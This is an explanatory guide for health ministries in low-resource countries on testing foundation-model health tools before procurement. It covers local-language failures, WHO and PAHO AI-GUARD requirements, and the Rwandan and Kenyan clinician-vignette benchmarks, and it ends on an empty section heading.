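# How health ministries in low-resource countries can evaluate foundation models before procurement

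## What a ministry is buying and what testing can show

Foundation models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, are large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. Companies and nonprofits now build health tools on them. Some are chatbots that answer pregnant women's questions over WhatsApp. Others are clinical decision support, software that advises health workers during consultations but leaves the decisions to them. Health ministries in Africa, South Asia and other low-resource regions receive offers of both, often built on models whose developers tested them mostly in other countries and in English. Before buying a tool, a ministry needs to know whether it works in local languages, under national treatment guidelines and when used by the ministry's own staff.

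### The model and the product

A ministry buys a product that combines a foundation model with instructions, reference documents, filters, an interface and support. The instructions are a standing text, normally hidden from users, that specifies whom the model is addressing and how it should reply. The reference documents are usually clinical guidelines. Software searches them for passages that resemble the user's question and gives those passages to the model with the question. Filters detect certain questions or answers, such as those that suggest an emergency, and substitute a fixed reply.

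Some products sold as AI contain no foundation model. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health*, a rapid review from late 2025, listed 258 organisations and classified 94 of them as advertising AI but probably relying on older techniques. A sensible first step is therefore to ask any seller for the name and version of the model its product uses.

A maternal-health assistant designed for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar shows how much the parts of a product other than the model matter. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes the assistant, which runs offline on an Android device using a small open model from Google and a library of 87 guideline documents. Ren tested it on 312 patient cases written by Kenyan nurses. Under the original instructions, it answered "see a doctor" in 32.7% of the cases, which is little help to a nurse who may be the only clinician on duty. Ren then rewrote the instructions to address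 the user as a clinician and to require first steps of treatment before any referral. With the same model and documents, the figure fell to 3.2%, and the share of an expert's key facts that appeared in the answers rose from 14% to 28%. Potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%. When Ren gave the new instructions to a different Google model of the same size, dangerous answers went from 4 to 11. All these figures come from an automated grader (a language model that scores another model's answers in place of a human expert), and clinicians have yet to check them.

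The documents matter just as much in individual cases. Ren asked two questions about one pregnant patient, one describing "severe nausea" and the other using the medical name for the condition, hyperemesis gravidarum. The everyday wording retrieved a treatment passage, and the answer named specific drugs. The medical term retrieved a definition and a student exercise, and the answer offered only an unnamed "antiemetic". On average, the small model conveyed more key facts without documents (33%) than with them (28%). Ren kept the documents because they let a nurse check each answer against its source.

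A change of language is a third way an unchanged model can fail. Ren withdrew a bilingual English and Swahili version of the instructions because nobody had evaluated it, so the prototype works only in English in a Swahili-speaking place. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, tested an Indian pregnancy chatbot with 150 questions in each language. The chatbot missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. Those counts are too small to rank the languages, but a test in English alone cannot detect failures of this sort. One fault came from a filter rather than the model, because the fixed emergency replies were at first available only in English.

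A model's score on a public benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, is therefore weak evidence about a product built on that model. Test results for the product itself can also become outdated. A University of Sheffield paper on health technology assessment warns that updates to models, prompts, data sources or safeguards can make it unclear exactly what an appraisal covered. With the Indian chatbot, for example, Jha and colleagues ran their main offline comparisons on GPT-4-Turbo, but the version that went live in January 2026 used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A ministry can limit this problem by contract, but only if it has recorded which version it tested.

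### Local validity and why it fails

Local validity is how correct, safe and usable a product's answers are for a country's diseases, guidelines, languages, medicines and health workers. A product can lack it for several reasons, which need different remedies.

The likely causes of a child's fever differ between northern Nigeria and northern Europe, and so does the right first test. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (2025) argues that a medical model has to account for regional disease patterns and available resources when applying guidelines. It proposes that local experts help define the measures used to evaluate the model.

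**National guidelines.** Nigeria's malaria programme requires a positive test before treatment and prohibits chloroquine for falciparum malaria, the most dangerous form. A model may have learned older or foreign advice. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could correctly name the guideline documents behind their answers, and no model did so more than 60% of the time for any country, region or international body. GPT-5 led in most regions but not in mainland China, where Chinese models did better, which suggests that a developer's home country affects its model's performance. Adding the national guideline to the reference documents is only a partial remedy. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) notes that when supplied text conflicts with training, a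 model may persist with what it learned or follow a flawed document too readily.

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a model to predict from clinic notes which anti-seizure drugs Ugandan doctors would prescribe. Neurologists who read the model's reasoning traced its errors to Western prescribing habits that took no account of local practice. According to the study, a usable tool must fit local drug availability, cost and follow-up in a setting where stock-outs are routine. Corrections learned from the records of 50 local patients brought the model's predictions closer to the doctors' prescriptions without retraining the model. Because the study measured agreement with the treating doctor, it doesn't show whether patients would do better.

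*Designing Trust*, a guide from the global health nonprofit PATH, describes how much health workers' training and roles differ between countries. A nurse in a Kenyan dispensary diagnoses, prescribes and refers. A Nigerian community health extension worker does triage, prevention and health education, and refers complex cases. Rwanda's primary care relies mainly on community health workers, who are recruited locally and given short training, and whose questions have since been collected in a separate test set. A correct drug dose may be what the Kenyan nurse needs but of no use to a worker who isn't allowed to give the drug. According to PATH, most existing test sets miss these differences because they draw on well-resourced hospitals and written medical exams.

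**Language and dialect.** The clearest evidence that a model can do well in English and badly in a local language comes from Nigeria. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian national guidelines, from 2 for correct down to -1 for actively harmful. Five small models that can run on a local computer averaged 1.57 in English and -0.03 in Hausa. One large model, accessed over the internet, scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa. Two of the small models had extra medical training, which did not help them in Hausa. Another small model answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili.

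The study is small, at 128 answers, and the second scorer put the small models slightly above zero, so it does not establish that they are harmful on average. Both scorers found a gap between the small and large models. That gap matters for procurement because a ministry with poorly connected clinics will be drawn to offline products, which run on small models. Results from the large version of a model family should not count as evidence for the small one.

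Even when a model nominally supports a language, it may have been tested on a different variety from the one people speak. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models scored 76 to 83 on the Pidgin of BBC broadcasts and about 54 on everyday Nigerian Pidgin. The scores measured overlap with a reference text, not clinical correctness. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues, 2026) found that both the choice of model and the language of the question affected answers about pregnancy.

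**Speech.** Many health workers would rather talk than type, which adds speech recognition as another component that can fail. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that speech recognition often misreads speech that mixes languages, particularly in noisy clinics, and gives "blood pressure low hai" as an example of how Indian health workers blend languages. If the software mishears the symptom, even a good model will answer the wrong question, so a test that uses only typed text will overstate how well a voice product works.

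### Four levels of testing

Testing can examine the answers a product gives, whether people use it, what they then do differently, and whether anyone's health improves. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 specialists helped draft, arranges these as four levels and gives a minimum test for each.

| Level | Question | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
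| 1. Model (system) | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Two or three criteria, at least one safety measure, a pass mark set in advance, and 30 to 50 test items with expert review |
| 2. Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | Automatic usage records showing who tried it and who came back; interviews; comparison of alternative versions |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | One behavioural measure, a short survey, an early-warning sign of harm and a check outside the product |
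| 4. Impact | Does it improve outcomes such as health? | A comparison group, a large enough sample, a frozen version or very few versions, and cost data |

The wording of levels 1 and 2 has changed between versions. The Agency Fund first developed the scheme, and its *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* defines level 1 as whether the "AI model" produces the desired responses. The 2026 playbook covers the whole AI system, including its data and software. A seller who reports having passed level 1 could mean either, and only the broader definition includes the instructions, documents and filters that changed the results in Zanzibar. At level 2, The Agency Fund looks for "meaningful interactions" and IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* covers whether users can access and understand the tool, while the 2026 playbook concentrates on engagement and retention. For a ministry,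 how the product behaves belongs under level 1, and how much people use it belongs under level 2.

The level 1 procedure is fairly simple. Abrol, Chia and colleagues illustrate it with a pregnancy helpline in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*. Experts write ideal replies to typical messages, the product answers the same messages, and graders compare the two. In one message, a woman reports headache, vomiting and trouble seeing, which together can be a danger sign in pregnancy, so the right response is to connect her to a nurse. The graders score relevance, empathy and completeness. A ministry would have to add correctness under its own guidelines, since a reply can do well on all three and still recommend the wrong drug. Abrol and colleagues also advise repeating the test, because the product can answer the same question differently.

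The playbook's minimum of 30 to 50 items is reasonable for a developer improving a prototype but small for a ministry deciding whether to buy. If a product gives a dangerous answer to one question in fifty, a test of 40 questions has about a 45% chance of producing no dangerous answers. With 150 questions, that chance falls to about 5%.

Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. In a randomised pilot of the Indian chatbot with about 30,000 users, Jha and colleagues found that people assigned to the new version sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages over 14 days as those assigned to the older scripted system. This is a strong result at level 2, but they note that it does not establish better knowledge, behaviour or health.

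### How products reach a ministry

In an open tender, a ministry publishes its requirements, companies bid, and officials score the bids against criteria announced in advance. Officials have to do some formal evaluation, because otherwise the award is open to challenge, but that evaluation may still be poor. If the criteria cover only price, company history and data hosting, the winning product can reach clinics before anyone has asked it a question in a local language.

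The other routes carry no such obligation. In a donor-funded pilot, the donor often chooses the product and decides what to measure. Some donors take measurement seriously. The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, fund a programme to evaluate decision-support tools for frontline workers in Africa and Asia, described in J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines*. According to an article in ThePrint, countries financed by the Global Fund have deployed donor-backed AI since 2018. The article also describes a tool built with Rwanda's government to detect mpox from photographs of skin. Whether a pilot produces evidence that a ministry can use depends on the terms of the grant, and a pilot that keeps running can become national policy without anyone deciding to adopt it.

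A memorandum of understanding with a company usually names no price and involves no competitor, so procurement rules may never apply. They may not apply to a free offer either, though it later takes up staff time and phone data and leaves the ministry dependent on a supplier that may start to charge. More than 200 of the 258 organisations in the Rethink Priorities review were for-profit. These arrangements appeal to ministers who need fast results. *Where Do I Start?* (Harvard, McLauchlan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Tony Blair Institute, which favours adoption, describes ministers of health under pressure from above for "quick wins".

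The risk to a patient is the same however the product came into use. It would therefore make sense for a ministry to test every product intended for clinical use, asking the same questions about a free chatbot as about a purchased one. *Asking What Matters* (Khokhar and Mateen, 2026), a guide for programme advisers, takes a similarly broad approach, applying one framework to both funding and procurement decisions.

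### Who decides what

The World Health Organization (WHO) addresses its recommendations on health AI to governments, but several bodies within a government have separate duties. Their names and powers vary by country.

The health ministry decides what problem the product should solve, which guidelines it must follow and which health workers may use it. The medical-device regulator, such as the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority, decides whether the product counts as a medical device and, if so, whether the company may market it. The product's stated purpose can strongly affect the regulator's decisions. The Indian chatbot, for example, is explicitly non-diagnostic, and a regulator may apply less strict rules to a tool that offers only information than to one that recommends treatment.

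An ethics committee protects people who take part in research. *Aletheia* (2026), on an offline diagnostic assistant in Uganda, reports that its planned clinical study needs approval from both Soroti University's review board and the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology. A ministry planning a trial should allow time for both kinds of review. Ethics approval permits a study but does not certify a product for national use, and it may not cover routine operation. In India, two ethics bodies approved a prospective trial of the chatbot. The partner organisations, however, ran the WhatsApp pilot on their existing platform, and the American university's board reviewed only the later analysis of de-identified data.

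The data-protection authority oversees where patient information goes, which matters much more for a product that sends each consultation to a server abroad than for one that keeps everything on the phone. The procurement authority oversees fair competition and value for money. Each of these bodies can do its job properly without testing whether the product's answers in Hausa or Assamese are correct under the national guideline. Unless the ministry runs that test or assigns it to someone, probably nobody will.

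Opinions differ more on where a ministry with little money and few specialists should begin. Some would start with questions written by the ministry's own health workers, because these cost little and expose gross failures before any patient is involved. Advocates of clinical trials reply that good answers on paper do not show that care improves, and they would require evidence from working clinics before a large purchase. A third group favours buying in small stages and monitoring use closely, because products change too quickly for one evaluation to stay valid. Others think that most ministries cannot do any of this well alone and should share the testing with other institutions and countries.

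## What WHO and its partners ask governments to do

WHO's main advice to governments on foundation models is in *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, which it published in January 2024 and later reissued. Its web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* still lists the document as guidance. The document covers "large multi-modal models", WHO's name for foundation models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and images. It also covers text-only models.

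### Developers, providers and deployers

The guidance divides responsibility into three stages. A developer trains the foundation model. A provider turns the model into a product, for example by adapting it or building it into other software. A deployer puts the product into use, and WHO names health ministries among the deployers. A large technology company can fill all three roles.

For the development stage, WHO asks governments to enforce data-protection laws, audit the early development of models and consider making developers register health algorithms early. Few low-income countries could impose any of this on a foreign company. But they could follow WHO's request that governments expecting to buy a product issue a "target product profile" describing what they want. A ministry could use the profile to specify which languages, guidelines and types of health worker the product must support,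 and whether it must run offline.

At the provision stage, governments decide whether to allow a product into health care. WHO wants them to assign a regulator to this task "as resources permit", and acknowledges that regulators in low- and middle-income countries are already overwhelmed by their work on medicines. The developer or provider of a product that counts as a medical device has to prove that it performs as marketed. Companies should also disclose what a regulator needs to judge safety, which may include source code, data inputs, model weights and internal test results.

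WHO's strictest request is that governments confine unapproved clinical decision support tools to authorised clinical trials or to "sandboxes", in which health workers try a tool in real clinics under safeguards and oversight. Taken literally, this would stop many donor-funded pilots in which staff use an AI tool to help treat patients. It is unclear what would count as approval in a country whose regulator does not assess software.

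WHO also wants governments to require impact assessments from providers and developers, covering ethics, human rights, safety and data protection. An independent third party should audit these assessments before and after the product's introduction, and the public should be able to read them. Once a product is widely used, WHO wants governments to require further independent audits, with published results broken down by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. A ministry should also ask for results by language, because the Nigerian and Indian tests found failures there. It should check the auditors' work too, because WHO warns that audits and impact assessments vary in quality.

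As a deployer, a ministry has its own duty not to use a product where it knows the product is unsuitable, and to put warnings about known risks where users will see them. If it goes ahead despite a clear warning, WHO would hold it accountable for the harm. A ministry that commissions a test therefore has to be ready to act on a bad result.

The guidance's advice on purchasing is its most practical part for poorer countries. A government can use a contract to demand transparency about training data, quality assurance, risk assessment and external audits. WHO says such terms may be critical where a country has neither a relevant law nor a regulator able to enforce one.

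An example in the guidance, reported in AuntMinnie's *WHO: AI use in low-income countries could be 'dangerous'*, shows why local checks are needed. In it, a health ministry in a low-income country asks a model to summarise how to treat a disease, and the model reproduces an approach that is appropriate only in a rich country. WHO also warns that, after purchase, a health system may come to depend on a model that its developer updates only for high-income countries.

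### AI-GUARD, from entry scan to signature

WHO's guidance tells governments what to require but does not include a form for officials to fill in. The *AI-GUARD Tool* provides one. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, published it with the Inter-American Development Bank in June 2026. Nothing in the tool's method is specific to the Americas. The tool is advisory and does not replace a country's regulator, legal review or procurement rules.

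An assessment begins with an entry scan that takes about five minutes. Officials answer seven questions about the project's objective, the reason for using AI, the type of project, its effect on decisions, the people affected, the evidence and the governance. Each answer scores from 1 to 4, and a higher score means more cause for concern. For example, a project "proposed mainly by an external partner, donor, or vendor" scores 3 on the question about the reason for using AI. Officials then average the scores into ratings of strategic value, risk exposure and preliminary readiness.

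The first rating, "strategic value", has a misleading name. A project with an undefined objective and no clear reason for using AI scores 4 on both questions, so it can receive a rating of "high". This sensibly pushes a vague project towards closer scrutiny, but a minister who sees only the summary could mistake the rating for praise.

The ratings then suggest one of three tiers. Certain features, including direct influence on diagnosis, national scale and effects on vulnerable or underserved people, put a project in Tier 3 whatever its average rating. Officials who are unsure which tier applies must choose the higher one.

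| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical uses | Drafting, translation, office work | Clinical decision support, public-facing apps, triage support | Diagnosis, eligibility, allocation of resources, national systems |
| Minimum score for public health value | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Minimum score for institutional readiness | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Minimum score for bias safeguards | None | 60 | 70 |
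| Longest time allowed to fix gaps | None given | 90 days | 60 days |
| Assessment expires after | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

All the minimum scores are out of 100. Officials calculate a project's scores by working through a checklist on governance, human control, bias and readiness for deployment. "Yes" earns two points, "partial" one and "no" none. Institutional readiness is the average of the scores for governance, human control and evidence. Public health value comes from a separate judgement of five factors, such as the clarity of the problem and the expected impact, and two teams could easily reach different figures for the same project.

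A Tier 2 or Tier 3 project cannot go ahead, whatever its scores, if it lacks a senior owner or a working way for a person to override the system. The same applies to a Tier 3 project that lacks a monitoring plan, independent validation or an evaluation of performance in different groups of people. The text is inconsistent on validation, because one passage on Tier 3 only "strongly recommends" it. A ministry would do well to follow the stricter rule.

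Before procurement in Tiers 2 and 3, the ministry should formally ask the seller for documents covering the product's intended use, the sources of its training data, its error rates, any outside validation, its known limitations and how the company announces updates. The ministry should also ask for the system's name and version, though a seller could take this to mean its own app rather than the foundation model. If a ministry adapts an open model itself, it takes on all the seller's duties.

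A named reviewing authority signs the final assessment. In Tier 3, the review team must exclude the project's leader and main developers and must declare any conflicts of interest. The result is "proceed", "reconsider / redesign" or a temporary conditional authorisation. A conditional authorisation sets a deadline and names a responsible person for each missing safeguard. Before full deployment, the oversight authority must sign a statement that the work is complete. PAHO is unclear about whether patients may use the product in the meantime. One passage requires the safeguards before "implementation" and another before "full deployment", which could allow a limited launch, so the ministry should settle the question in writing.

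Even after sign-off, any update to the underlying model triggers a new assessment in Tier 3, and a major update triggers one in Tier 2. Foundation models change so often that this rule could require several assessments a year unless the contract specifies a fixed version.

### The tool applied to a pregnancy chatbot

Suppose a donor proposes a WhatsApp chatbot for pregnant women, which a company would supply. The chatbot is meant to improve access to services (2 points), the idea came from outside (3) and the ministry would be buying a product (2). These scores average 2.3, which is moderate. The risk is also moderate, because the chatbot supports decisions without making them (2) and serves the users of one programme (2). There is some pilot evidence (2) and informal oversight (2), so the third rating is in the middle band like the other two, and the chatbot is placed in Tier 2.

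The chatbot moves to Tier 3 if officials describe the same women as underserved, because the fourth answer on the "people affected" question then applies and the risk average rises to 3.0. A national launch would also move it to Tier 3. Most chatbots that a ministry buys for areas with few clinics probably belong in Tier 3, even though PAHO lists public-facing apps under Tier 2.

Tier 3 normally requires a person to approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. A chatbot that replies to women within seconds cannot meet this condition unless a nurse reads every message first, which would remove much of the reason for buying it. PAHO allows the system to act with a person able to step in, if the ministry justifies this looser arrangement and it passes legal and ethical review. The ministry would need nurses who can take over a conversation, a record of when they did so, and an official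 with the power to switch the chatbot off.

The bias score raises a different problem. Three of its seven items give points for documenting the training data, checking that the data represent the population, and examining "proxy variables", which are inputs such as a patient's address that can stand in for wealth. These items suit a risk calculator built on a known set of records, but the seller of a chatbot built on a closed foundation model often cannot answer them because the model's developer has not disclosed the data. With no points on these three items and full marks on the other four, the chatbot scores 8 out of 14, or 57, and misses the minimum of 70. If a lenient reviewer marks two of the three as "partial", it scores 71 and passes, although what it tells pregnant women affects neither score.

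The tool's main limitation for a buyer is that its scores mostly measure whether a ministry and a seller have prepared properly, rather than whether the chatbot's answers are right. The item "Subgroup performance metrics evaluated" earns two points if someone has tested the chatbot in each language, even if it missed emergencies in one of them. PAHO requires the ministry to set its own minimum for performance, since a fall below "pre-defined thresholds" must trigger suspension, but it does not suggest what those thresholds should be.

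### Questions for a buyer

PATH and K4DD, a programme led by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, published Khokhar and Mateen's guide in June 2026. According to Smart Thinking's *AI for global health* (2026), a notice for the launch event, it is meant to help readers question claims and weigh evidence on safety, equity, performance and value for money. One early part deals with the stage at which an adviser meets a tool, which matters because a prototype and a product already running in 200 clinics call for different evidence. The six main subjects give a buyer a ready order of questions. For a ministry considering a chatbot, they might include:

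- **The problem.** Which health problem would the chatbot reduce, and how large is it? Would more nurses, a phone line or a printed guide do more for the same money?
- **The data.** Which countries, languages and patients do the training and test data come from? Where will women's messages go, and who can read them?
- **The technology.** Which foundation model and version does the product use? What did it get wrong, and who ran the test?
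- **Implementation.** Who will use it, on whose phone, and what happens when the network fails? Who receives the women it refers?
- **Governance and accountability.** Who can switch it off, who approves updates, and who compensates a patient after a harmful answer?
- **Economics and sustainability.** What will it cost per user once the grant ends, including the staff who supervise it?

The first question is the easiest to skip when a product is free. In a commentary from Pakistan on maternal and child health, Mustafa argues that the sector has no systematic way to ask what the greatest need is, what AI can and cannot support, and what "people, money, and a functioning system" would solve better. AI-GUARD covers part of this with a question about why AI is necessary, but a poor answer only raises the project's concern score. A ministry that starts with the problem can turn down an unnecessary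 product before paying for any tests.

### WHO's work in 2026

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, considered the regulation of health data, digital health and AI in May 2026. WHO's background report, *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026), says that AI applications have spread faster than many countries' capacity to regulate them. It emphasises good local data and sound information systems but proposes no performance standard for any product. Much of it concerns WHO's digital health strategy for 2028 to 2033, with a draft due at the 2027 Assembly.

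Transform Health (2026), a coalition that works on digital health, wanted a firmer result and called on member states to commit to a resolution on health data governance for adoption in May 2027. The resolution would set standards for national laws and for sharing data across borders. That could make it easier for countries to test products together, but each ministry would still have to decide how many wrong answers it would accept from a product.

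In September 2026, WHO (2026) released a report on the ethics review of health research involving AI, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers. The report is relevant to a ministry planning a trial or research pilot, but not to one making an ordinary purchase.

WHO runs the Global Initiative on AI for Health with two other UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The three agencies are developing frameworks for benchmarking AI performance and quality and for validating products, which is the work most relevant to buyers. WHO's January report to its Executive Board gave no completion date for the frameworks, so a ministry already considering an offer should plan to do without them.

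### Thresholds, money and staff

None of these documents sets a minimum share of correct answers or a maximum number of missed emergencies. A good argument against a single binding figure is that the same error rate has different consequences in different places. Suppose a chatbot catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. If one message in ten is an emergency, it misses five emergencies in every 1,000 messages, and about two thirds of its alarms are real. If one message in 100 is an emergency, it misses one in every 2,000 messages, but only about one alarm in six is real, and the false alarms could fill a small clinic. A ministry also has reason to demand more from a chatbot where women can phone a nurse at any hour than where the nearest clinic is a day's walk away.

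A binding figure could also favour the largest companies. WHO's expert group raised this concern about assessing every foundation model, because perhaps only the dominant firms could afford to comply. WHO made no recommendation on whether regulators should assess all foundation models or only the largest. Rules written in other countries may also suit low-resource countries poorly. *Interdisciplinary collaboration framework on AI tools for Philippine healthcare* (2026), a University of the Philippines paper, finds that existing frameworks cover a product's whole life but were designed for high-income countries.

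These reasons justify different figures in different countries, but they do not justify having none, because a ministry without a figure can be talked into accepting any test result. WHO could require each government to publish its own limits before testing begins, and could offer worked examples for common products.

WHO would make companies carry out impact assessments but does not say who should pay the independent auditor. An auditor whom the seller chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a donor that funded the product may want it to succeed. If the ministry pays, the money comes out of a budget that also has to cover medicines. The ministry could choose the auditor and have bidders include the fee in their price, although this might discourage small local firms. PAHO asks for a 24-month estimate of running costs and a named source of funds, which at least reveals the cost of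 supervision before a grant ends. Mustafa considers donor funding of AI tools unsustainable.

Ministries without technical staff get the least help. PAHO estimates that its Tier 3 form takes 25 to 35 minutes to fill in, but independent validation and tests in several languages can take months, and someone has to judge whether the seller's evidence justifies a "yes". PAHO suggests that universities, health agencies in other countries, regulators or independent experts could review the assessment, and says that ministries may request technical cooperation.

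A ministry in this position could still send the seller PAHO's list of documents and refuse to continue if important answers are missing. It could also limit itself to Tier 1 uses, such as translating internal documents, until it finds a partner for clinical uses. Judging the model's answers takes less technical skill than one would expect from the forms. An experienced nurse who knows the national guideline can tell whether a reply about bleeding in pregnancy is safe, and the ministry already employs such nurses.

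## The case for testing on locally written questions

A ministry can collect questions from its own health workers, put them to every product on offer, and ask experienced local clinicians to score the answers. The argument for starting with this test is that it shows most of what a buyer needs to know before any patient uses the product. It takes weeks or months rather than years, and it treats all sellers alike. It also checks directly for the faults that testers found in Nigeria, India and Zanzibar. A bad result can be enough to reject a product, because one that gives dangerous answers in a test should not be used in a clinic. A good result is less conclusive, and most of the disagreement is over how much it shows.

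### The Rwandan method

The best method to copy comes from Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built in five steps.

1. **Collecting.** The team recruited 101 community health workers in four districts through the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which manages the national community health programme. At one-day workshops the workers learned to describe a patient's situation, the background, their own assessment and what they did, and then to ask a question. The result is a vignette, a short patient case that ends in a question. Over three weeks they recorded 7,143 vignettes in Kinyarwanda on a phone app.
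2. **Screening.** Six nurses listened to the recordings and rejected 1,534 that were inaudible, badly structured or too incomplete for a clinician to answer. That left 5,609, about a fifth of them on malaria.
3. **Translating.** Eight linguists corrected the software's transcripts and English translations. They had to change most of the first 2,784 translations, which came from a local tool, but very few after the team switched to GPT-4o.
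4. **Answering.** Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered 5,422 of the questions, as if running an advice line. Five models answered the same questions.
5. **Grading.** Six senior doctors scored the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Two doctors scored each answer separately and then discussed any difference of more than one point. The team dropped 18 questions on which they could not agree, which left 506.

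The doctors graded the answers using a rubric of 11 criteria, each scored from 1 to 5: agreement with medical consensus, understanding of the question, knowledge, reasoning, irrelevant content, missing information, severity of possible harm, likelihood of harm, clarity, fit with the local context, and demographic bias. PATH's guide gives the wording for every score. For severity of harm, a 1 means that the advice could be life-threatening and a 5 that it is entirely safe to follow. The guide suggests practising on at least ten cases before grading starts and having a third, more senior doctor break ties. It also allows a ministry to drop criteria that matter less for its purpose.

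A ministry can do this with far fewer than 5,000 questions, and it needs clinicians' answers only if it wants to compare the product with people. The Rwandan team paid nurses about $0.48 for each question they screened and linguists about $1.13 for each one they reviewed. At those rates, 500 usable questions would cost a little under $900, plus training, travel and phones. Grading costs considerably more. PATH's experience in Kenya suggests inviting more people than the plan requires, because some nurses did not come, some wrote fewer cases than expected and some cases were poor.

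### What the Rwandan scores show

In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and the open medical model Meditron-70B 3.99. Gemini scored an average of 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. Newer models have replaced all five, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer today.

The language results are more useful. Four of the models lost an average of 0.15 points in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians. Meditron's output in Kinyarwanda was unusable, so Rutunda and colleagues left it out of that comparison. A ministry that had seen only Meditron's English score might have thought it a reasonable choice for an open model. Twenty questions in Kinyarwanda would have been enough to rule it out, even without a rubric.

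The doctors graded different questions in the two languages, so some of the 0.15-point loss could come from the questions themselves. Asking the same questions in both languages, as Gabriel and colleagues did with English and Hausa, avoids this problem.

The test was also easier than real use in a clinic would be. The health workers had learned to include everything an expert would need, the nurses had removed vague questions, and the linguists had corrected speech recognition errors. A product in real use will receive vague questions and speech recognition errors. It would make sense for a ministry to keep some of the rejected recordings as a separate part of the test. The right response to an incomplete question is often to ask for the missing fact, and a product that guesses instead should lose marks.

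### Nurses' cases in Kenya

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same method with nurses in Kenya. The researchers started with 7,606 cases from 145 nurses in three counties. Fifty-one doctors, more than half with under a year's experience, wrote answers by hand. Removing unsuitable cases and 231 poor answers from the doctors left 5,107 cases. The researchers drew 507 of these from 12 areas of nursing, and six family physicians graded the answers without being told who or what had written them.

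| Part of the rubric (5 is best) | Doctors | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| No critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| No irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91 to 4.94 |

These gaps are large, but they do not show that the models are better doctors. Each model had instructions to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines. The doctors had only to advise a nurse as they normally would, and could assume the nurse knew the basics. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent, and that a lower score may reflect a sensible allowance for what a clinic can afford.

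The comparison between models matters more to a buyer, but the test did little to distinguish them. All five had a better than 90% chance of scoring 4 or more on nearly every part of the rubric. Agreement between graders was also weak, ranging from -0.10 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average of 4.6 for one bidder and 4.5 for another is therefore not a good reason to award a contract.

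Ordinary cases will probably separate the newest models even less. A ministry choosing between products needs harder test cases, such as ones where the national guideline differs from foreign practice, the usual drug is out of stock, or the nurse mixes two languages in one sentence.

One of the five models, Google's MedGemma, is open and small enough to run on modest local hardware, and it scored close to the others. That is encouraging for clinics with poor internet connections, but the Kenyan test was entirely in English. The small models in the Nigerian study did reasonably well in English but failed in Hausa.

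### Longer answers and higher scores

The Kenyan doctors' answers had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rutunda and colleagues noticed that their graders, too, seemed to prefer the models' fuller and more structured answers. The Rwandan general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for leaving nothing important out, as one would expect if their answers were short. Some of the models' lead over clinicians is therefore probably due to their longer answers.

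Longer answers also scored higher in experiments on other tests. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to the same cases, and both scored higher with longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of language models as graders, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one set of questions.

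*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives a different cause. It also found that longer answers to a given question scored higher, but whole sets of answers averaging about 520 characters scored no better than sets averaging about 230. Its explanation is that graders with a strict rubric reward answers for the criteria they cover, and covering more criteria usually takes more words. The Kenyan results fit this fairly well. Gemini wrote the longest answers but did not come first, while DeepSeek wrote the shortest of the five and still scored far above the doctors.

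If that explanation is right, the remedy is mostly to change the rubric. A rubric that gives points for every possible diagnosis will favour long answers, though a nurse with a queue of patients may need only two sentences. A ministry could add a criterion for whether the first action is easy to find, and it should grade answers at the length the product will show on a phone. It could also give all bidders the same word limit, provided the product keeps to that limit after purchase.

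### A local product that got worse

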